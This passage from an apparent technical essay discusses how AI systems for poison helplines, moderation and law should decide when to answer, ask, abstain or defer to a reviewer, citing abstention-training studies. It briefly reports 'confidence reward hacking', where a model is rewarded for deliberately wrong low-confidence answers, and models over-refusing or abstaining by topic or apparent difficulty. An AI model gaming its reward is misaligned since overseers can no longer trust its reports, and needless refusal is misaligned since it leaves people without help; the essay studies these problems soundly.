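When the caller has given a rough figure, the system can work out how likely the true figure is to fall on the other side of the cutoff. For example, the parent of the child who swallowed 2,100 mg guesses that the child weighs 15 kg. If the guess is within 10% of the true weight, and every weight in that range is equally likely, there is about a 12% chance that the child weighs less than 14 kg and should go to hospital. With the penalties above, 12% is far over the threshold, so the parent should weigh the child now or go to hospital. The penalty of 50 may be too high here, because a child just over a dose limit is usually in less danger than one far over it. A helpline might reasonably assign a lower penalty to a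 miss of a few milligrams per kilogram.

When experts disagree about the standard, a system deployed by a helpline should apply that helpline's limit. A general chatbot has no organization setting its limit, so it should say which guideline it is following and still make a recommendation, because the parent has to act tonight.

### Conditional answers

A conditional answer to the parent would be: "If your child weighs less than 14 kg, go to hospital. If not, stay at home. If you can't weigh her, go." It contains the same information as a question followed by a verdict but needs no reply, which helps if the parent might hang up or stop reading after the first message. It also remains useful after the conversation ends. A parent told to go to hospital if the child starts vomiting can follow that advice hours later.

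The default in the last sentence of the example matters as much as the first two sentences, because a conditional answer without a default doesn't help someone who cannot find out the fact.

Asking a question is better than giving a conditional answer when there are many branches, since few people could follow an answer with eight. It is also better when the caller would have trouble judging the condition. Most parents can read a set of scales, but "if her breathing is laboured" asks them to make a clinical judgment, and a system could learn more by asking what they see. A conditional answer also reveals which facts would change the advice, which is a drawback if the caller has a reason to want a particular answer.

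Asking first and giving a conditional answer are both wrong when checking the fact would take too long. "Go to hospital if the ketone level is high" is bad advice for a very sick patient who would have to go across town for test strips. In that case, the system should give the urgent instruction first and ask its questions while the caller is acting on it.

### Whether models ask for the deciding fact

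HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, includes a direct measure of this. For each of its 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for judging the model's last reply. Each criterion that the reply meets adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and the score is the total divided by the maximum possible. If a reply meets criteria worth 7, 5 and −4, and the maximum is 20, it scores 8/20, or 40%.

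One of HealthBench's seven themes is *context seeking*, which covers whether a model notices that important information is missing and asks for the most useful part. Another, on uncertainty, separates doubt that more information could remove from doubt that it could not. The emergency theme has a category for cases that are emergencies only if some unstated fact is true, where a good reply might ask for the fact or give a conditional answer. In OpenAI's first results, which are for models that are now old, context seeking was one of the themes on which models did worst. HealthBench scores only one reply, so it can show whether a model asked a sensible question but not whether the user's answer led to better advice.

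Models that can recognise an ambiguous question often answer it without asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that when researchers asked models outright whether a query was ambiguous, the models often correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply answered the queries, they almost never asked for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, at about 5%, and most others were near zero. Giving the models retrieved documents made them better able to answer but even less likely to ask, which is a concern for any hospital or company that connects a model to its own records.

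The 60–80% figure covers only ambiguous queries, and a model that called everything ambiguous would score 100% on those. Asking few questions isn't always a fault, since a model can also handle ambiguity by stating its assumption or giving a conditional answer. Even so, the gap suggests that models ask too few questions partly out of habit, and not only because they fail to detect ambiguity. In the moderation tests, though, models often failed to detect that a fact was missing.

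The penalty for a mistake also seems to have little effect on whether models answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. They told the models they could answer "I don't know" and would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. By the rule above, the confidence needed to answer rises from 50% to 99% across that range. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points a question, compared with zero if it never answered.

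Overconfidence may explain part of this result, because a model that is sure of every answer would behave the same way even if it took the penalty seriously. But Mohamadi and colleagues report that models sometimes acknowledged the penalty and reasoned about their own uncertainty, and still answered. They conclude that instructions are not enough and that models have to learn in training when to abstain. The models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to a stated penalty. A developer can easily check this by running the same cases with a low and a high penalty and comparing how often the model abstains.

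### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The most detailed guidance on asking questions in OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, is in the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025). It tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first try to find the missing information from the context or by searching. It should then usually attempt an answer and say what further information would improve it, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

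Two of the examples show that the choice between answering and asking depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York and mention that there are others, since a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. If a user sends a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pills are for, the model should ask for the name on the label instead of guessing that they are ibuprofen, because a mistake could poison someone.

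OpenAI advises the model to mention its doubts whenever they would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't measure how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so it isn't enough to calculate the threshold *L*/(1 + *L*). It also suits factual questions better than triage. Not answering a question about the population of Paraguay does little harm, but not answering the parent of a seriously ill child can be as bad as wrongly telling them to stay at home.

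OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current edition, from 29 October 2026, is built around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, covers being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The edition also has a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

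The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to an earlier one in philosophy and in practice. He also criticized many of the new examples because several considerations all support their answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict. OpenAI had a different aim for the examples, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described in March as often showing a hard request near an important decision boundary.

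*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is, by its own account, the final authority on Anthropic's vision for its Claude models. It asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. On long tasks that Claude carries out alone, it treats waiting for a person's reply as a real drawback, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it continues with other work. The best time to stop and ask is just before an action that would be destructive or hard to undo. As in the triage example, a question is worth most when a mistake would have serious consequences.

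Anthropic and OpenAI started from different views of rules but are now fairly close on the need for judgment where rules fall short. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally prefers good judgment applied in context to clear rules and decision procedures, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous requests. OpenAI combines hard rules that nobody can override with a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change. It argues that explicit rules reduce variation between similar requests and give the public something definite to criticise. But it also accepts that rules will never capture everything that matters, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address.

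### Objections to holding back

**Declining to answer can do harm.** The first rule gave abstaining a score of zero, but a person who gets no advice may do something worse than follow imperfect advice. If abstaining costs *a*, the system should answer when

*p* > (*L* − *a*) / (1 + *L*).

With *L* = 9, the threshold is 90% if there is no penalty for abstaining and 50% if the penalty is 4. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one is always at least 50% likely, so with a penalty of 4 the system has no reason to abstain. The penalty depends on who else can help. It is small if a nurse picks up the call within a minute and large if the caller is alone at night with a chatbot. Developers who test only whether a system's answers are right will miss this penalty.

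**Caution can send too many people to hospital.** A 2% threshold allows up to 50 needless visits for every emergency. If 10,000 callers each had a 5% chance of an emergency, sending them all would catch 500 emergencies and cause 9,500 needless visits. Under the example's figures, that is still better than keeping everyone at home, with a total loss of 9,500 compared with 25,000. But those figures count each visit separately, and needless visits lengthen the queue for everybody. If that raised the loss per needless visit from 1 to 3, the threshold would rise to 5.7% and the same callers should stay at home.

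So the objection is sound when the harm of a false alarm is set too low. It is also a reason to ask more questions. If a question that settled the matter did 0.1 units of harm per caller, asking all 10,000 would do 1,000 units, far less than sending everyone to hospital or sending no one. Blanket caution may also do harm in training. Anthropic worries that a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, could learn more broadly to put protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs.

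**People can misstate the deciding fact.** A parent has little reason to lie about a child's weight, but someone who wants a refund or a prescription, or wants a nude picture to stay online, may lie. The two-action rule applies here too. Suppose that wrongly leaving a picture up does three times as much harm as wrongly removing one. A platform should then reject the claim that a picture is for health education if the chance that the claim is false is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The chance that the claim is false will rise once people learn that it works, because more of them will make it dishonestly.

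The constitution recommends a similar exercise, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send a given message and chooses the best policy for the whole group. It says Claude should refuse the most dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would do harm. In most cases, which are far less extreme, the system can make lying harder. It can ask "How much does she weigh?" before it mentions the 14 kg limit, ask for a document, or look for evidence in the case itself, such as the words "Breast Cancer" at the top of the picture. A conditional answer is a poor choice when people have a strong motive to misstate a fact, because they can learn from it what to claim.

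**Fixed rules are more predictable.** A rule of 150 mg per kg gives two callers with the same facts the same advice, and anyone can check whether the system followed it. A model that estimates probabilities and weighs consequences anew each time may advise them differently, and it is hard to tell why. Anthropic grants that rules can make a model's actions more predictable, and its constitution adds that they make violations easier to spot and the model harder to manipulate.

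The usual reply is that a rule gives bad results in cases its writers did not foresee. Exceptions, such as the one for deliberate overdoses in the Oregon guideline, can cover the known cases, but each adds a condition that a system can misread.

A helpline can keep much of the predictability without fixing every answer in advance. The weights *F* and *M* are value judgments, which its medical staff can set once, publish and apply to every caller. The model then only has to estimate the chance of an emergency, and the staff can check those estimates against what happened to past callers. If the system sends too many children to hospital, the staff can find out whether its estimates are too high or whether they gave too little weight to the harm of a needless visit.

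## Training models to follow the decisive fact and to abstain

A helpline can train its system on the cases of the 13 kg child and the 15 kg child together, so that it learns to give different advice for each. It can also train the system to abstain when it can't tell whether a child is above or below the weight cutoff. Researchers have mostly studied these two aims separately, and have tested abstention mainly on trivia and mathematics.

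### Training on edited pairs

Ordinary training data contains accidental patterns. If 100 messages in a helpline's records mention that it is late at night, and the child needed hospital in 80 of them, a model could learn to send every child with a night-time message to hospital and be right 80% of the time. Training can correct this by adding an edited copy of each message, with the child's weight changed so that the correct answer reverses. The correct answer is then hospital for 100 of the 200 night-time messages and home for the other 100, so the hour no longer predicts the answer, but the dose per kilogram still does.

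In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had crowd workers edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to reverse the label. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited texts did badly on the other set, while those trained on both did well on both.

The gains did not always carry over to other data. William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman reported the same year that models trained on edited sentence pairs generalised no better than models trained on ordinary data. One likely reason is that editors change only some of the facts that matter. If every pair in the helpline's training set changes the weight, a model can do well in training by reading only the weight, and then miss a change in the amount swallowed.

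PairCFR, a method from 2024, is designed to prevent this. It also trains the model to represent cases with the same answer similarly and cases with different answers differently, which encourages the model to use the whole text. In the test of decisive evidence described earlier, though, a model trained with PairCFR had a balanced accuracy only about two points higher than the same model without training.

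*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) applies the idea to newer language models, comparing training on factual questions alone with training that also includes questions about what would have happened if one thing had been different. A trainer could go further and reward pair accuracy, giving credit only when a model gets both halves of a pair right.

High scores on new pairs can be misleading. The fine-tuned legal model in *PROSE* scored well on them but ruled every bare accusation proved. The experiment with BERT and RoBERTa suggests that a training set also needs edits that should not change the answer. The most useful check is a set of pairs by different writers that change facts the training pairs did not change.

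### Why the usual reward teaches guessing

Developers teach models to reason mainly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that scored well. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right receives an average reward of *p*, and "I don't know" receives 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

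Many training methods score several attempts at the same question and compare each score with the average. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention gets 0. If a model guesses seven times, abstains once, and gets one guess right, the average reward is 1/8. The right guess is above that average, and the abstention is below it, along with the wrong guesses. Training therefore makes abstaining rarer on questions the model can't answer reliably.

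*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence was off by an average of 37 percentage points, the same error it would have had if it had claimed to be certain of every answer.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues propose a small change they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*L*. As the previous section showed, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

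Two figures describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of cases a system answers itself, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. A system can always lower its risk by answering fewer cases, so neither figure means much without the other.

On 2,538 hard competition problems in mathematics, raising the penalty *L* from 0 to 1 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% of the problems to 6.3%, while right answers fell only from 88.5% to 87.6%. At *L* = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.8%, but right answers fell to 62.9% because the model declined to answer a third of the problems.

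The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on short medical exam questions from the MedMCQA collection. They then tested it on MedQA, whose longer questions describe a patient. The table gives percentages.

| Penalty *L* | MedMCQA coverage | MedMCQA selective risk | MedQA coverage | MedQA selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 49.9 | 100.0 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 53.8 | 40.7 | 75.6 | 43.4 |
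| 2 | 21.1 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 13.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| 10 | Under 1 | – | Under 1 | – |

The model stayed cautious on the longer questions. It answered about one in fourteen with *L* = 5 and fewer than 1% with *L* = 10. Abstaining on nearly every question makes it useless as a medical assistant, but the policy is sensible for such a weak model, since a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence and none of the medical models was right more than 87% of the time when it answered.

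When the penalty was mild, the mathematics model abstained mostly on problems it would probably have got wrong. With *L* = 1, it usually abstained on 154 problems, and the version trained without a penalty answered only 34% of those correctly, compared with 88% of all problems. With *L* = 10, it usually abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalised version answered 75% of those correctly.

One way to recover answers lost to abstention is to pass each declined problem to a model trained with a lower penalty. A chain of all five models, ending with the unpenalised one, got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, close to the unpenalised model alone. Without that last model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the single model trained with *L* = 1. On these problems, most of the benefit came from choosing a mild penalty.

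### Training the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues leave the decision to abstain until later and train the model to state an accurate confidence. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one loses *q*². If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

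*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term vanishes when *q* = *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. With *p* = 0.6, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also increases its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The exact penalty formula matters because some formulas can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. If a trainer replaces the squared penalty with the logarithmic one common in forecasting, an honest 50% guess earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence earns about 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking* and shows that it can happen on real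 datasets. The squared penalty avoids it only if it is weighted no more heavily than the reward for being right.

The next table compares RLCR with the usual reward. "Confidence error" is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA confidence error | Accuracy on six other datasets (%) | Confidence error on the six |
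|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| Usual reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the confidence error on familiar questions. On datasets the model had not trained on, the error was seven times as large. If a helpline set a confidence threshold using familiar calls, answers above it could be right at a quite different rate on a new kind of call.

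Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the mathematics problems. At each penalty, the RLCR model answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold for that penalty. The figures are percentages.

| Penalty *L* | Reinforced Hesitation: coverage | Selective risk | RLCR: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9 | 6.7 | 94.7 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 91.8 | 6.6 | 86.8 | 6.7 |
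| 5 | 87.0 | 6.0 | 86.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 65.6 | 4.2 | 45.3 | 5.7 |

Reinforced Hesitation did better than RLCR at high penalties. RLCR gave nearly the same results for penalties of 2 and 5, although the confidence threshold rises from 67% to 83%, so the model must rarely have stated a confidence between those figures. The comparison isn't quite even, because it used one RLCR model but a separate Reinforced Hesitation model for each penalty. If a helpline changed its penalties, it could keep the RLCR model and adjust the threshold, but it would have to retrain a model that had learned a single penalty.

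### One model for several levels of caution

A single model that adjusts its caution when instructed would not need retraining for each level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by stating the penalty in the prompt, but the share of problems it declined varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across separately trained models.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, had more success. They give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and *c*, a value between 0 and 1, for a safe *fallback*, such as abstaining or undoing a change to a database. Answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above *c*. This is the three-way reward on another scale, with a fallback reward of 0.8 corresponding to a penalty of 4.

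Ordinary training often failed with this reward. In a maze with a safe square near the start, a model trained with one standard method ended up always taking the safe square at every value of *c* the researchers tried from 0.3 upwards. On average, an attempt earns a reward equal to the model's current success rate. If that is below *c* at the start of training, the fallback gives a higher reward, and the model settles on it before learning the task. It then gets little evidence that would change its behaviour. If it makes a real attempt 1% of the time, a group of eight tries contains no attempt in 92% of cases, so all eight earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

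Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − *c*) log *P*(success) + *c* log(1 − *P*(error)).

The logarithm of a small probability changes steeply, so a rare success has a large effect on training. Suppose that of eight tries, one succeeds, five fall back and two fail. With *c* = 0.4, the success gets ten times the weight of each fallback.

The formula also has the side effect of encouraging some attempts when the chance of success is below *c*. If an attempt at a question would succeed with a fixed probability *p*, the best policy always attempts it when *p* is at least *c*. When *p* is lower, the best policy still attempts it a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, that is 40% of the time, whereas the best policy under the plain reward would never attempt it.

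The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with five instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer (*c* = 0) to avoiding guesses (*c* = 0.8). On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the most cautious instruction cut errors from 79.1% of problems to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but the model was still less reliable than the instruction implies. A model that answered only when it was at least 80% likely to be right would get fewer than a fifth of its answers wrong. This model's success rate was at most 17.8%, so at least a third of its answers were wrong.

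The instructions also had an effect outside mathematics. On AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and underspecified questions from fields including medicine and ethics, the model's F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.47 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.68 at *c* = 0.8. A standard model of the same size scored 0.59.

A fallback can also improve performance on the task itself. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a model trained with credit for a safe finish (*c* = 0.5) won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. Without that credit, it won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Many of these errors came late in the game, when it could earn credit only by gambling.

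### Asking for the missing fact

"I don't know" is little help to someone who could supply the deciding fact. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) therefore reward a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining and then naming what is missing or asking for it. In one of their examples, the model has to find the value of *x*² + *y*, but the problem never defines *y*.

On an unanswerable question, the model being trained gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. A small language model judges the explanation. On an answerable question, the model being trained gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for "I don't know". The results below are percentages from the researchers' own test.

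| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Trained with no penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
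| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

A small trained model explained what was missing more often than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (2025). But five examples in the prompt achieved much of the gain without training, raising the share of correct explanations from 0.6% to 44.4%. Models also easily learn to decline too much. Without a penalty for false refusals, the model in the third row declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered.

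The reward still favors guessing when a question is answerable but the model can't solve it, because a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. Abstain-R1 learns to notice when a problem lacks information, which a helpline needs when the parent forgets to mention the child's weight, but it doesn't learn to abstain when it has every fact and is still unsure.

### Leaving the decision to a separate filter

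A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that selects which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. For the simpler filter, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability to match past accuracy. Their learned *selector* is a copy of the model with a small add-on trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.

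On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised coverage from the simpler filter's 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Almost all of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter let through only two answers. At the 65% threshold, both methods answered about the same share of questions, but the selector's risk was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter.

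Neither filter worked well on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The selector's risk there was 43.0%, lower than the simpler filter's 63.6%, but answering nothing would have scored better under the study's scoring. At the 85% threshold, a third of the answers the selector showed were marked wrong. Strict marking explains part of this, since a review of a sample found correct answers that the automatic marking had rejected. Even with those corrections, the selector did not clearly do better than answering nothing. Both datasets are short factual questions in English, so the change from one to the other is small compared with moving from one hospital's patients to another's.

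Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself with penalties for wrong answers, in twelve runs, and found no consistent gain from the variations they tried. They suggest a possible obstacle, the reverse of the collapse in the maze. If the model answers in every attempt in a group, raising the penalty and the threshold together lowers all the rewards by the same amount. Comparing each reward with the group's average cancels the change, so a model that never abstains isn't trained to start.

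Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue that training for abstention may not be needed. They train a model only to be accurate, then add a filter. To compare this fairly with trained abstention, they adjust the filter until both systems answer the same share of questions. The table shows selective risk in percent with a probe as the filter, averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

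| Abstention training | Its own risk | Filter on the original model | Filter on the model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

TruthRL is the strongest of the three trained methods, and the version in the table uses the same reward as Reinforced Hesitation with *L* = 1. Its advantage over a filter on the original model came from better answers. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those that a good filter on the original model declined, so TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline. When the filter was applied to an equally well-trained model, TruthRL's advantage disappeared.

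The remaining difference is only about one point, and TruthRL was slightly better on the two models not designed for extended reasoning. The stronger argument for the filter is that its threshold can be set anywhere, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. If a helpline's medical staff decide that needless hospital visits do more harm than they had assumed, they can adjust a filter the same day. They would still need to check it on their own calls, because the TriviaQA selector transferred badly.

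### From trivia to close judgments

Most of these experiments use questions with one checkable answer, and the rewards penalise all wrong answers equally. In triage, some wrong answers are worse than others. As the previous section showed, a child with a 5% chance of an emergency should go to hospital. But a reward with *L* = 9 favours any answer that is more than 90% likely to be right, so it would teach the model to answer "stay at home". A trainer could fix this by using the earlier penalties of 50 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit.

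Disputed labels cause a different problem in moderation and law. Suppose six moderators in ten would remove a post. If the training label is the majority verdict, it is always "remove", and RLCR rewards the model for being certain. If each label is the verdict of one moderator picked at random, RLCR trains the model to state 60% confidence, and a platform can see from this that the post is contested. Developers who want a model to recognise such cases should therefore keep the individual verdicts.

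A model can also learn to abstain on whatever looks hard. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, models trained with a penalty abstained on 60–95% of the complicated puzzles and far fewer of the simple ones. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that the researchers examined, the model's stated reason was time or effort, such as the puzzle taking too long. The *L* = 10 model abstained 72% of the time on one puzzle that the unpenalised model always solved. How hard a case looks is a poor guide to how close it is to the point where the right answer changes. A rambling message about a child far below the dose limit looks hard, while "13.8 kg, 2,100 mg" looks easy but is very close to the limit.

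Abstaining by topic is a similar mistake. A system might learn to abstain whenever a parent mentions paracetamol, however small the dose. The choice of training examples can affect how likely this is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained probes to predict whether a passage answers a question. For the unanswerable examples, they gave some probes a passage on the right subject that lacked the answer, and gave others no passage.

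The on-topic passages worked better. On new articles, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.947 with them, compared with 0.923 otherwise, and Gemma 2 9B had 0.934, compared with 0.904. Removing a passage also changes the length of the text, so the passages' topic may not explain the whole difference. When used to filter answers, the better probes kept more right answers but also more answers to unanswerable questions.

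Matched questions can show whether a model abstains by topic. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses 800 pairs in which an answerable and an unanswerable question concern the same paragraph, so a model that went by topic would treat both alike. But a question whose answer is missing from a paragraph is still different from a close case. For the child who swallowed 2,100 mg, a set that tests closeness could look like this, assuming that a parent's guess is within 10% of the true weight:

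| What the parent reports | Possible dose | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 kg, measured | 145 mg per kg | Stay at home |
| 14.5 kg, guessed | 130–159 mg per kg | Weigh the child, or go to hospital |
| 30 kg, measured | 70 mg per kg | Stay at home |
| 30 kg, guessed | 63–77 mg per kg | Stay at home |

A model that abstains on the whole topic gets three of the four wrong. One that abstains whenever the word "guessed" appears gets only the last wrong. To get all four right, a model has to work out whether the doubt about the weight could change the advice.

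No published study appears to train a model to abstain on minimal pairs like these. The closest is probably Abstain-R1, whose 50,000 training items come in pairs, but it concerns missing information and its reward scores each question separately. The legal pairs in *PROSE* do differ by a decisive fact, but they train a model only to reach a verdict, with no option to abstain. For a numerical rule, such an experiment would take little work, because software can write the cases and calculate the right response to each. For a contested post or a legal balancing test, people would first have to judge how close each case is.

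## Passing close cases to people

A helpline that passes its uncertain calls to a nurse benefits only if the nurse handles those calls better than the system would. Suppose the system is uncertain about 100 calls and would get 60 of them right. Passing them to a nurse who gets 90 right gains 30 correct decisions. A nurse who gets 65 right adds only 5 for the same work, and one who gets 55 right loses 5. The system's uncertainty is the same in all three cases, so it can't decide whether to defer from its uncertainty alone.

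### When deferring helps

Let *p* be the chance that the system is right about a case and *r* the chance that the reviewer is. If every mistake is equally bad and reviews cost nothing, the system should defer when *r* is greater than *p*. If a mistake costs *L* and a review costs *c*, it should defer when

*r* − *p* > *c* / *L*.

If one mistake is as bad as ten reviews, a review is worthwhile only when the reviewer is more than 10 percentage points more likely than the system to be right. The reviewer who gets 90 of the close calls right easily meets that condition, but the one who gets 65 right does not.

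These chances apply to individual cases, and a reviewer's average can hide how useful they would be on some of them. Suppose the reviewer who gets 65 right is correct on 40 of the 60 calls that the system gets right and on 25 of the 40 that it gets wrong. Passing all 100 calls to the reviewer gives 65 correct decisions, but passing only those 25 would give 85. Perhaps this reviewer is good at judging a child's breathing over the phone and poor at arithmetic. No system could pick out the right calls perfectly, but one that learned this pattern would make much better use of the same reviewer.

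Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called this approach *learning to defer* in *Predict Responsibly*. In their example, a model that looks for skin cancer is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. The model should still answer if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, though a model that considered only its own doubt would pass these cases to the doctor. Because a doctor can run further tests, the model should sometimes defer even when it is fairly confident. They add that if a reviewer is biased against some group of people, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

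### Training a system to defer

Madras and colleagues train the model on the result of the whole system, including the person. If *s* is 1 when the model defers and 0 when it answers, the loss for each case is

(1 − *s*) × (loss from the model's answer) + *s* × (loss from the person's answer).

Training for ordinary abstention uses a fixed penalty instead of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to using the person's loss if that loss is the same on every case. A fixed penalty is therefore enough only when the person handles every case equally well.

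Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into an objective that works with ordinary neural networks. They give the model one extra output, "defer", alongside its usual answers, and minimise

−log *P*(right answer) − *m* log *P*(defer),

where *m* is 1 if the person got that training case right and 0 otherwise. They proved that a model that minimises this loss perfectly defers exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

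Suppose the evidence in a post gives a 60% chance that "remove" is right and a 40% chance that "keep" is right. If the moderator gets such posts right 90% of the time, the ideal outputs are 32% for "remove", 21% for "keep" and 47% for "defer", so the model defers. If the moderator gets them right only half the time, the ideal outputs are 40%, 27% and 33%, so the model answers "remove" itself.

A developer could instead train the model first, estimate the person's accuracy separately, and compare it with the model's. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to do well on every case. In their example, the data contain two groups of cases, and the person is perfect on the larger one. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and may fit neither, while one trained together with its deferral rule can leave the larger group to the person and learn the smaller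 one well.

When several reviewers are available, the system also has to choose among them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the theory to this case. It also suggests that a language model could pass its uncertain cases to more specialised models, but leaves extensive tests on real data to later work.

A helpline that uses a commercial language model usually can't retrain it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to pass a case to a person. One way to apply it is to measure the model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree. The system then learns from reviewed cases how often the model is right at each level of agreement. It gets no feedback on the answers it accepts without review, so an early run of lucky answers could make it overestimate the model's accuracy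 and stop sending cases for review. To prevent this, it uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviewed cases.

The method also takes account of how busy the reviewers are. The system defers when the model's estimated accuracy is below

1 − *M* / *L*,

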